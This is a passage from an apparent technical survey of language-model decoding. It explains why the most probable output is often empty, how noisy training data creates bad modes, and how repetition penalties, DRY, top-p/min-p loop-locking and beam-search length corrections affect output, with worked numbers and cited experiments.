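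Alpaca and Guanaco had fewer empty modes, as expected from training on examples that always contained a full response. Fine-tuning still left some bad modes. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt.

Most of the prompts that gave LLaMA-7B a non-empty mode asked for a single fact. For the two fine-tuned models, the prompts with empty modes were generally much more open-ended than the rest. So the risk of an empty mode depends on how many good answers a request allows, as well as on their length.

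### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty translations as evidence of a serious error in the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because the most likely output can be bad even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly.

Suppose there are $N$ good texts, all equally probable, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples has been replaced by noise, drawn evenly from $M$ bad texts. Each good text then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/M$. A bad text is the mode whenever

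$$\varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

With 10 bad texts and 20 good ones, as there might be for a simple sentence to translate, the mode is bad only if noise exceeds one third of the data. The author of a scientific abstract might face 100 independent choices between two equally good wordings, which gives $2^{100}$ good abstracts. With the same 10 bad texts, the threshold falls to about 8 in $10^{30}$. If even one training example in a trillion were noise, a perfect model would have a bad mode, although only one in a trillion of its samples would be bad.

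The most probable text is a bad one for the same reason that a generic reply can be more probable than any specific one. There are few bad texts, while the total probability of good texts is divided among very many.

Real training data contains noise of this kind. Yoshida looked at the German–English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs, or roughly one in 256, the German side has text and the English side is empty. For a typical sentence with more than 256 equally good translations, the empty translation would therefore be the most probable. Eight independent two-way choices of wording already give 256 translations. Filtering out the empty pairs would not remove all of the noise, because other pairs are cut short. In one, the English for a German clause meaning "And the lyrics continue:"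 is just "And".

The best evidence that noise can do this in practice is an experiment by Ott and colleagues (2018), which Yoshida describes. They added training pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. When 1% of the pairs were copies, beam search of width 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points. At 10%, every search method except greedy decoding lost more than half its accuracy. Each source sentence has many translations but only one exact copy, so the copy corresponds to the bad text in the argument above.

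Model error can still contribute to empty modes. The story endings that GPT-2 learned from were much cleaner than translation data, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that its empty modes come from model error, probably because fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what the base model had learned about when to stop. The training set-up can matter too. Shi and colleagues (2020) gave a translation model a different end token for each position in the sentence, so that what it learned about stopping later in a text would not carry over to the first position. Beam search then produced far fewer empty translations.

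Other kinds of noise harm sampling more than they harm search. If each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a perfect model's samples will contain about ten mistakes each, while its mode, the single most likely output, will contain none. The mode is untypical, as it was with the biased coin, but here it is better text than the samples.

### The most probable text of a given length

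Excluding the empty output can show whether better text ranks next. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of exactly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens. The table gives their results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, using natural logarithms.

| Length in tokens | Log-probability | What the most probable translation mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | nothing (empty output) |
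| 4 | −9.22 | the deaths |
| 6 | −9.77 | the deaths |
| 8 | −10.37 | the deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | the deaths, the country and the bomb |
| 12 | −9.60 | the deaths, the country, the bomb and the tourist area |

At 4 tokens the output was "Four people died". At 12 it was a complete headline: "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty output was only about five times as probable as this full translation. The 12-token version was also more probable than the 6-, 8- and 10-token ones, so a longer text can be more probable than a shorter one when it fits the source better. With other sentences too, very short limits tended to give fragments, but once the limit left enough room, the most probable text was nearly always grammatical and faithful to the source. The 30 published examples of GPT-2's story endings, chosen at random, were all grammatical and relevant,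 and none repeated the earlier text.

This counts against the view that high probability is bad in itself. It also counts against an explanation reported in the 2024 survey, that even the most probable outputs have such low probability that small estimation errors determine which one ranks first. If that were the cause, the most probable text of a given length should often be poor too.

The limit of 12 tokens is a serious weakness, however, because a text that short has hardly any room for a loop. The researchers stopped there because fixing the length makes the search much slower. All the candidates are less probable, so the program can discard fewer of them early. Stahlberg and Byrne had some evidence for translations of ordinary length, from running the slower search on 48% of their sentences. Without a set length, exact search had returned empty translations. When they forced it to match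 the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 for beam search.

For longer outputs from their own models, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method. They trained a classifier to predict from a partial output how many tokens were left, and used its predictions to steer beam search towards texts that would finish naturally at a chosen length. They compared this with a beam search that blocked the end token until that length and then forced it. With a beam width of 5 and the length of the human translation as the target, the steered search found the more probable translation 62.5% of the time, and the other search did so 26.4% of the time. With length fixed in this way, the search that more often found the more probable translation also produced better ones, scoring 63.9 against 59.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation keeps the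 meaning.

They also tried the steering on base LLaMA-7B, this time with a classifier trained to predict whether a reward model would approve of the finished answer. Human raters preferred the steered answers 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier selected for quality directly and ordinary beam search from a base model is a weak baseline. Neither experiment compared the steered output with good sampling.

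For long open-ended text, the earlier evidence against favouring high-probability output still holds. Beam search often produced repetitive loops in Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, and nobody has computed the exact mode for a 200-token story.

### From translation to open-ended writing

Translation papers report that search makes output too short, while papers on story writing report endless repetition. The two tasks differ in so many ways, including model size and text length, that it is hard to tell why the problems differ. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, built an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

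They took transcribed TED talks, with about 206,000 German–English and 231,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs for training, and cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length, leaving the English side whole. At 100%, the task is ordinary translation. At 50%, the model receives the first half of the source sentence and has to fill in the rest. At 0%, it receives nothing and can generate any English sentence. They trained a separate transformer for each step of ten percentage points, with the same design and settings, and repeated everything three times from different random starting points. They decoded without length correction and allowed up to 300 tokens.

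With the full source, beam search gave translations that were slightly too short, and a little shorter as the beam widened. As the researchers cut more of the source, the length bias became extreme and began to depend heavily on beam width. Wide beams gave output that was far too short, while greedy decoding gave output that was much too long.

Repetition also rose steadily as the source shrank. With the full source, the translations repeated themselves almost exactly as much as the human ones. When the model saw only 10% of a German sentence about a child born in New Delhi, beam search of width 4 wrote "a child" eight times in a row and stopped. Other outputs became generic. From the first tenth of a sentence about a man flying from Lagos to Los Angeles, it produced "I'm going to show you a couple of examples of how this works." Repetition was worst under greedy decoding and fell as the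 beam widened, and Riley and Chiang suspect that this is because wide beams leave less text in which to repeat anything. (Their beam-search results leave out the 0% case. With no source, every input is identical, so the search returns the same sentence thousands of times.)

They then drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. At every setting, the samples were no more repetitive than human text. They were also close to the right length, though slightly short when most of the source was present. The models had learned how long English sentences are and how rarely they repeat themselves, and both faults appeared only when the researchers searched for probable text.

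The same model can give output that is too long under greedy decoding and too short under a wide beam. Riley and Chiang point out that this happens even with a crude model that ignores context completely and always gives "the" a probability of 0.06, the end token 0.05, and every other word less. Greedy decoding writes "the" forever, but the most probable complete output is empty, with a probability of 0.05, since "the" followed by the end token has a probability of only 0.003. Random samples are jumbled but average about 19 words. Riley and Chiang saw the same three faults in their own models when the models had little of the source to go on, and therefore suggest that neural models may still be too insensitive to context.

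Riley and Chiang were surprised that search length bias grew as a model saw less of the source, since other researchers had reported the bias mostly for translation. The noise argument predicts this growth, because when a model sees less of the source, more sentences would be acceptable and each would be less probable. Riley and Chiang suggest that others had missed it because models for open-ended writing usually train on much longer texts, and because people rarely use beam search with them.

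One of Riley and Chiang's results fits the noise argument less well. Label smoothing is a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. It spread the models' probability much more widely, but had almost no effect on repetition or on the length of beam-search output. A wider spread of probability is therefore not enough to cause these faults, and Riley and Chiang do not settle what else changes as a task becomes more open-ended. They used beam search here and did not compute exact modes, and they mention another study in which label smoothing did affect the length of the mode.

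Real story writing shows the same split. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, GPT-2 models given short prompts wrote rather short stories with beam widths of 5 and 10, and extremely long ones with greedy decoding. Most of the beam-search stories still looped, despite being short. Beam search had opposite effects on length in dialogue and summarisation, so the bias depends on the task as well as the search. According to Riley and Chiang, the 2019 study by Holtzman and colleagues found that generation stopped immediately with beam widths of 64 or more.

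### Newer models

The translation systems date from 2022 or earlier, GPT-2 from 2019, and LLaMA-7B from early 2023. Nobody appears to have published exact modes for any newer model. The closest recent work draws samples from a distribution weighted towards the mode.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)^\alpha.$$

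With $\alpha = 1$ this is plain sampling, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches likelihood-maximising decoding. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the distribution one token at a time and approaches greedy decoding. Suppose first token A leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and first token B leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the totals for A and B, 0.4 and 0.6, and picks A 31% of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, the method squares each text's probability before adding them up, and picks A 57% of the time.

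Models can still reason well when their output is chosen for high probability. Karan and Du start from an ordinary draft, repeatedly rewrite it from a random point onwards, and accept or reject each rewrite according to its probability. With this method, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models were nearly as accurate on maths problems as models trained by reinforcement learning, and more accurate on some other tasks.

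These results give little evidence about whether the mode is too short, because the method takes the length of the text as given. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), likewise defines a separate sharpened distribution for each length. If a single sharpened distribution covered all lengths, most answers could easily be empty. For example, the model from the start of this section gives an empty answer once in a thousand samples. If all its other answers were as probable as the 20-token one, such sharpening would make 2.7% of answers empty with $\alpha = 2$, 43% with $\alpha = 3$, and 95% with $\alpha = 4$, the value Karan and Du used.

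How far it pays to lean towards probable text varies from problem to problem. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved that if $A(\alpha)$ is the chance of a correct answer, then

$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} = A(1-A)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones, both measured at the current $\alpha$. More sharpening helps as long as correct answers are the more probable ones, and hurts otherwise. In the limit, all that matters is whether the single most probable correct answer beats the single most probable wrong one. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 16 on 20 maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem needed $\alpha = 16$ for its best accuracy, another was always right by $\alpha = 2$, and several did best in between.

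Wider beams have not shown the same benefit. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity to guide beam search in three models with 7 billion parameters, on 5,975 reasoning questions, and found no gain at any width. The search's bias towards short output probably doesn't explain this, because perplexity is an average over tokens. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that averages can even favour long responses, since later tokens tend to be more predictable.

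Post-training makes a current chat assistant less likely to have an empty mode in two ways. It makes an immediate stop much less probable, as the figures for Alpaca and Guanaco suggest, and it narrows the range of answers, so that each likely answer has more probability. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the poems began with "Upon". But assistants also write long answers. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a 500-token answer would have a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and an empty answer would be more probable unless the model gave an immediate stop a smaller probability than that. An empty answer is much less likely to be more probable than a one-line factual answer.

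## Sampling rules and repetition penalties

An exhaustive search for the most probable output often finds an empty one, so practical systems choose one token at a time and can fall into repetitive loops. Developers offer several controls that act just before the system picks the next token. Some drop improbable tokens, and others lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text.

### Min-p sampling

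Unlike top-p sampling, min-p sampling compares each token with the most probable one, and keeps token $v$ only if

$$P(v) \ge \beta \max_w P(w).$$

In the soup example, "good" was the top token at 0.40. With $\beta = 0.2$ the cut-off is 0.08, which removes "purple" at 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.04 and all five tokens stay. If the top token had a probability of 0.95, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would put the cut-off at 0.095 and remove everything else. Min-p allows variety when probability is spread over several tokens and very little when it is concentrated on one. This suits ordinary text, but inside a loop the next repeated token has most of the probability, so min-p removes the alternatives.

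### Presence, frequency and multiplicative penalties

The three most common penalties act on single tokens. Let $c_v$ be the number of times token $v$ has already appeared, with $z_v$ for its score as before. For tokens with $c_v > 0$, the new scores are:

$$\text{presence: } z_v - \alpha \qquad \text{frequency: } z_v - \alpha c_v \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \begin{cases} z_v/\theta & z_v \ge 0 \\ \theta z_v & z_v < 0 \end{cases}$$

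A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from a token's score whether the token has appeared once or fifty times, while a frequency penalty subtracts more with each use. Subtracting 1 from the score divides the token's odds relative to unpenalised tokens by $e$, or about 2.7.

The multiplicative version is usually called the repetition penalty. *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives 1.2 as a standard value for $\theta$. The formula needs two cases because dividing a negative score by 1.2 moves it towards zero, which makes the token more probable. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, still gives the formula with division only.

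Even with two cases, the multiplicative penalty is flawed because it depends on where zero falls among the scores. That position has no meaning, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a used word has a score of 20 and an unused one 18, which makes the used word 7.4 times as probable. With $\theta = 1.3$, the used word's score falls to 15.4 and the unused word becomes far more probable. Subtracting 19 from both original scores gives 1 and −1, with the same probabilities as before, but the penalty now lowers the used word's score only to 0.77, leaving it 5.9 times as probable as the unused word.

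In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) found that the share of used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Hollows also ran five models twice with greedy decoding and $\theta = 1.3$, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs, although most of these differences followed from a single early one. With a presence penalty, the text was identical both times. A value of $\theta$ that works well for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

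Penalties on single tokens also damage text that has to repeat the same tokens. In JSON, a common format for structured data, every record needs the same braces, commas and quotation marks. On 200 real-world templates, Hollows found that 97% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with $\theta = 1.1$, and 23% with $\theta = 1.3$.

Hollows lists presence and frequency penalties as free of this problem too, but did not test them on JSON. Chen and Wang's results suggest that they can also do harm. A frequency penalty of 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens reduced the share of valid JSON from 26.7% to 15.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.3% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the same window raised it to 51.1% and 35.6%, presumably because it ended loops that would have left the output unfinished. Each figure comes from only 45 outputs, but a mild multiplicative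 penalty can evidently make valid JSON more likely, even though a strong one breaks the format.

### N-gram blocking and DRY

N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of $n$ tokens already in the text:

$$z'_v = -\infty \quad \text{if } (y_{t-n+1}, \dots, y_{t-1}, v) \text{ has already appeared.}$$

Banning repeated $n$-grams makes long exact loops impossible. With $n = 4$, it also prevents a four-token company name from appearing in full more than once.

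DRY, short for Don't Repeat Yourself, looks for sequences too, but applies a penalty instead of a ban. At each step, it compares the most recent tokens with earlier parts of the text. Let $n(v)$ be the length of the longest match that token $v$ would extend. The new score is

$$z'_v = z_v - \lambda b^{\,n(v)-a} \quad \text{if } n(v) \ge a,$$

and otherwise the score stays the same. The usual settings are $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on the", with one token per word. The last five tokens match the opening, so "mat" loses $0.8 \times 1.75^3 \approx 4.3$, which divides its odds by about 73. "Sofa" loses nothing.

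To protect formatting, DRY never penalises certain tokens, called sequence breakers, and never extends a match across them. By default they are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, measuring how often a new token extended an exact repeat of at least four tokens from earlier text. DRY reduced this from 12.4% of tokens to 6.5%, the multiplicative penalty to 8.3%, and n-gram blocking to 4.3%. Penalising random tokens as often as DRY intervened had almost no effect, so DRY's benefit comes from penalising the tokens that would extend a repeat. People who compared outputs with and without DRY judged DRY's better at avoiding loops in 48% of cases, worse in 7%, and tied in the rest.

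The researchers also checked for side effects on Llama-3-70B using three benchmarks. MT-Bench scores chat answers out of 10, MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Control | Tokens extending a repeat | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
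| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

On these figures DRY looks almost free, though later tests on smaller models found a substantial cost.

In another test, on the two smallest models without DRY, combining a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 raised the share of repeating tokens from 10.6% to 13.6%. Many people use these settings to improve quality.

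### When a sampler can leave a loop

Chen and Wang explain how such settings can trap a model. They start from a loop that has already begun and ask when the sampler can still leave it. As long as the loop continues, each next token is known in advance, so the researchers can compute its probability at every position without generating anything. If $s_i$ is the loop token's probability after the sampler has applied its penalties and cut-offs, the chance that the loop lasts for $m$ more tokens is

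$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} s_i.$$

Under plain sampling, every loop token has a probability below 1, so the model always has some chance of leaving the loop. Top-p sampling can remove that chance. With p at 0.9, once the loop token's probability reaches 0.9, the sampler drops every other token and picks the loop token with probability 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. The model can leave the loop from any unlocked position, so it is trapped only when every position is locked. In Chen and Wang's tests, half the sentences had reached this point after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

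A penalty of $d$ on the loop token divides its odds by $e^d$. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so with the penalty applied before top-p, the position is locked whenever

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \ge 9e^{d},$$

where $q$ is the model's original probability for the loop token. A fixed penalty therefore only raises the threshold, from 0.9 to 0.961 for a penalty of 1, 0.985 for 2, and 0.9945 for 3. If the penalty also lowers the scores of the alternatives, the position can lock sooner.

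In this example, a model repeats "The soup was good." in a loop. Every token except "The" is nearly certain, and the only alternatives to "The" are tokens that the text has not used, such as the end token. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they rise with each copy, as they do in real loops. They are the values before the top-p cut-off of 0.9 is applied.

| Earlier copies | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 2 | Penalty of 0.5 per copy |
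|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 (locked) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.97 (locked) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.99 (locked) | 0.93 (locked) | 0.03 |
| 32 | 0.996 (locked) | 0.97 (locked) | 0.00003 |

Without a penalty, "The" is locked by the fourth copy. A fixed penalty of 1 would leave it unlocked at four copies but locked at eight, and a fixed penalty of 3 would delay locking until between 16 and 32 copies. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per copy soon exceeds the model's bias toward the loop. Chen and Wang proved that a penalty that keeps growing guarantees escape under top-p, provided that the combined probability of the unused tokens never falls below some minimum.

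A frequency penalty may stop growing in practice because programs often count only recent tokens. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, counts the last 64 by default. In a 16-token loop, a token that occurs once per copy is therefore counted at most four times, so a penalty of 0.5 per use stops at 2. The frequency penalty then behaves like the fixed one in the table.

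To see how often real models lock, the researchers took 150 of their repeated texts and checked whether the last ten copies were fully locked. Top-p sampling at 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the texts locked, depending on the model. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% locked, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens left at least 56% locked. A frequency penalty over the full text left none locked.

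Min-p with $\beta = 0.1$ offered no better protection, leaving 85% to 100% of the texts locked. It locks a position when the best alternative is less than a tenth as probable as the loop token. This can happen when the loop token's probability is well below 0.9, if many tokens share the rest.

Lowering the temperature makes matters worse by locking more positions to a single token. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature before top-p by default, so a setting of 0.7 sharpens the probabilities first. A position is then locked when its most likely token has an original probability of 0.823 or higher, instead of 0.9.

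Locking only partly explains why loops last. At a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, nothing can lock, but 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured outputs still looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the recommended settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40 and 54. A loop can last without locking if each copy is very likely to lead to another. If that probability is 0.99, the loop has a 37% chance of lasting 100 more copies. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the counts to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama, but Llama then produced only 46.7% of the requested items, compared with 66.1% under the recommended settings.

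### Short runs between breakers

DRY's penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, so it should eventually break any loop. Its sequence breakers, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, can prevent this in structured output, which is full of them and loops more often than prose.

A match can't cross a breaker, so if a loop's longest run between breakers is $g$ tokens, the match never exceeds $g - 1$ tokens. With the default settings, this caps DRY's penalty at 4.3 for $g = 6$ and 13.1 for $g = 8$, however many times the loop repeats.

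Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon after every few tokens of ordinary sentences. Of the texts that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY added when the runs were six tokens long, and 0.2% when they were eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, no text stayed locked with DRY. When six models wrote freely with DRY on, all 199 loops that appeared had runs of seven tokens or fewer.

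Removing the breakers altogether eliminates these loops but damages the formatting. The share of valid JSON fell from 31.1% to 17.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 26.7% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Weidmann and colleagues also found that DRY penalised a token the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and at 1.2% with them.

Chen and Wang's repair keeps the breakers and counts repeats as well. Let $c(v)$ be the number of earlier places where the same 24 tokens as the most recent ones came just before $v$. This match may cross breakers. The extra penalty is

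$$\lambda \cdot 3^{\,c(v)-2} \quad \text{if } c(v) \ge 2,$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$ as before, and the sampler applies whichever is larger, this penalty or DRY's own. It starts at 0.8 and triples with each further repeat, to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6, so it soon outweighs the model's preference for the loop. It only stops growing at the edge of its 4,096-token window.

They tested the repair on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. They also tried the count without DRY's penalty for match length. The table also gives maths results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its success on 160 requests to repeat a given text word for word.

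| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops reaching the limit | MATH-500 | Requested copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 126 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 29 |
| With DRY and the count | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| With the count only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 76 |

Adding the count to DRY reduced the number of outputs with loops from 167 to 34, and the remaining loops ended by themselves. However, it did not fix the loss of accuracy caused by DRY itself, which ranged from 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points across two models and two sets of maths problems. This is probably because mathematical working has to repeat expressions, and DRY penalises repeats as short as three tokens. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$, then gave its final answer as $(a+5)(a+2)$.

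This seems to contradict the results for Llama-3-70B, where DRY barely lowered the GSM8K score. Weidmann and colleagues looked for matches only in the last 1,024 tokens, but that explains only part of the difference. When Chen and Wang used the same window, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its usual result on MATH-500. They suggest that their smaller models and harder problems account for the rest. Nobody seems to have tested DRY on a large reasoning model with problems that need long working, so the Llama-3-70B result is only weak evidence that DRY would do little harm there.

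Using the count only is the better choice for reasoning, because accuracy stayed close to normal on both models. DRY has one advantage for lists, which is that the share of requested items in the output was 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points higher than with the count only on four of the five models.

### A comparison in production

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, compared several remedies in a system that explains banking software. Under greedy decoding, 77.3% of the system's runs contained loops. Some repeated the same business rule, some listed one method name over and over, and some wrote the closing keyword "endif" until the output reached its limit.

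A presence penalty of 1.2 worked only for the business rules, where none of 30 outputs looped, compared with 4 and 9 out of 30 in two runs without the penalty. It failed on the method names and on "endif". Chen and Wang's analysis may explain these failures. Under greedy decoding, a fixed penalty of 1.2 ends a loop only if, at some position, the loop token is less than about 3.3 times as probable as the best unused alternative. A loop of very short, fixed strings may never contain such a position.

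Beam search with a width of 5 still looped in 60% of runs when the program kept searching after it had found five complete outputs. With early stopping, which ends the search at that point, none of the 20 runs looped. Beam search alone therefore did not prevent looping, which is consistent with the warning in the survey by Wang and colleagues that it is prone to repetition. A candidate caught in a loop never finishes, so stopping as soon as five others have finished helps to exclude it.

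The banking task is easier than story writing because its outputs have a natural end. The beam-search tests measured only loops and running time. Likelihood-maximising search favours short text, so it would be worth checking whether any outputs without loops were incomplete.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on pairs of outputs, one correct and one with the same line repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. This reduced the loop rate from 60% to 2% for method names and from 45% to zero for "endif". Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each kind of loop. Fine-tuning takes more work than changing a setting, but it was the only remedy besides beam search that worked on all three kinds of loop.

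### What developers recommend

Qwen's *Quickstart*, the official guide to the Qwen3 models, warns against using greedy decoding in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, because of the risk of "performance degradation and endless repetitions". For the later 2507 versions of Qwen3, it also suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 if outputs are repetitive, but notes that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

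The recommendations had changed by Qwen3.6. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, gives the newer values in the table. In all five rows, top-k is 20 and min-p is 0, which turns min-p off.

| Model and mode | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 to 2 if needed |
| Qwen3-2507, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 to 2 if needed |
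| Qwen3.6, thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6, thinking, web development | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Both changes make loops easier to leave. By Chen and Wang's formulas, with temperature applied before top-p, the older thinking settings lock a position onto the loop token once its probability reaches about 0.85. Raising the temperature to 1.0 moves that threshold to 0.95. In non-thinking mode, a presence penalty of 1.5 raises the threshold from about 0.73 to 0.92. Qwen doesn't say in these pages that loops were the reason for the changes. The multiplicative penalty stays at 1.0, which turns it off.

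A user pointed out on Qwen's model page that two sections of the developer's documentation for Qwen3.6-35B gave different recommended values for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, one with a presence penalty of 1.5 and the other with 2.0. The same user later reported that the two sections agreed.

Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 for a similar reason. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. Users have long lowered the temperature to get more reliable answers, but with models like these, doing so can make the answers worse.

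### Fluent but wordy answers

None of these controls makes a fluent answer concise. The penalties apply to tokens or sequences already in the text, but a wordy answer can restate the question, add several caveats and offer further help without repeating a phrase. Weidmann and colleagues say DRY addresses exact repeats, not repetition of meaning.

Suppressing exact repeats can also produce near-repeats. When Chen and Wang added their count to DRY, fewer of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs were repetitive overall. But the share with no exact loop that was made up mostly of nearly identical lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

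A presence penalty lowers the scores of used words relative to all unused tokens. These include the end token, but also any unused word that could open a new sentence, so the penalty doesn't favour stopping over adding more. DRY can make an output longer. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-4B solved without DRY but failed with it, 58 had DRY outputs that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

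## Length penalties, limits and stop-token adjustments during decoding

Developers who want shorter or longer text can change how beam search scores its candidates, set limits on length, or raise the score of the end token. They need these controls over where the text ends because repetition penalties don't make stopping more likely than starting a new sentence.

### Beam search scores that depend on length

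Beam search normally ranks finished candidates by log-probability. Translation researchers offset its bias towards short output by changing that score. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the output, the usual alternatives are

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\big((5+|y|)/6\big)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \log P(y \mid x) + \gamma\,|y|.$$

Dividing an output's log-probability by its length is called length normalisation. *Neural Text Generation* (2017), a practical guide, points out that this amounts to taking a root of the probability. An output of four tokens at 0.5 each has probability $0.5^4$, and its fourth root is 0.5, so the search compares outputs by their typical token probability. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), length normalisation is the most widely used correction because it has nothing to tune.

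The middle formula comes from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). When $\alpha$ is 0 there is no correction, and larger values favour longer output. The constant 5 weakens the correction for short outputs. With $\alpha = 1$, increasing the length from one token to seven only doubles the divisor, whereas dividing by length alone would multiply it by seven.

The last formula adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every word or token, which has the same effect as multiplying each token's probability by $e^\gamma$.

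Suppose beam search has two finished answers, one with 4 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 and one with 12 tokens that each have a probability of 0.7.

| Score | 4-token answer | 12-token answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.77 | −4.28 | Short |
| Google's formula, α = 0.6 | −2.17 | −2.29 | Short |
| Google's formula, α = 1 | −1.85 | −1.51 | Long |
| Division by length | −0.69 | −0.36 | Long |
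| Reward of 0.1 per token | −2.37 | −3.08 | Short |
| Reward of 0.3 per token | −1.57 | −0.68 | Long |

The long answer scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.68 or the reward exceeds about 0.19. These scores don't measure whether the extra eight tokens are useful.

Google's researchers first divided each translation's score by its length, then tried dividing by the length to the power $\alpha$ instead, and values of 0.6 to 0.7 usually worked best. They settled on the formula above, combined with a coverage penalty, which lowers a translation's score if the model's attention has skipped part of the source sentence. On English to French, the BLEU score was 30.3 with neither correction, 31.2 with the best length correction alone, and 31.4 with a mild coverage penalty alone. Adding a length correction to that penalty brought no further gain, and they used an $\alpha$ of only 0.2 in their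 main experiments. Much of the benefit of favouring longer translations apparently came from recovering source text that shorter ones had left out.

Both corrections helped much less with models that Google had also trained by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring translations, where the best combination added only about 0.2 BLEU points. The researchers think this is because these models had already learned to translate the whole sentence without adding to it.

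### Tuning a reward for each word

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, compared length normalisation with a word reward, which they tuned for each system. They translated about 1,000 sentences, compared the lengths with those of human translations, and adjusted the reward by the rule

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \eta\,\big(|y_{\text{human}}| - |y_{\text{model}}|\big),$$

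where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the translations are too short, the reward goes up, and if they are too long, it comes down. Repeating this until the reward settled usually took minutes to hours. The table shows their results for Russian to English. Length is again relative to the human translations.

| Score | BLEU, width 10 | BLEU, width 1,000 | Length, width 10 | Length, width 1,000 |
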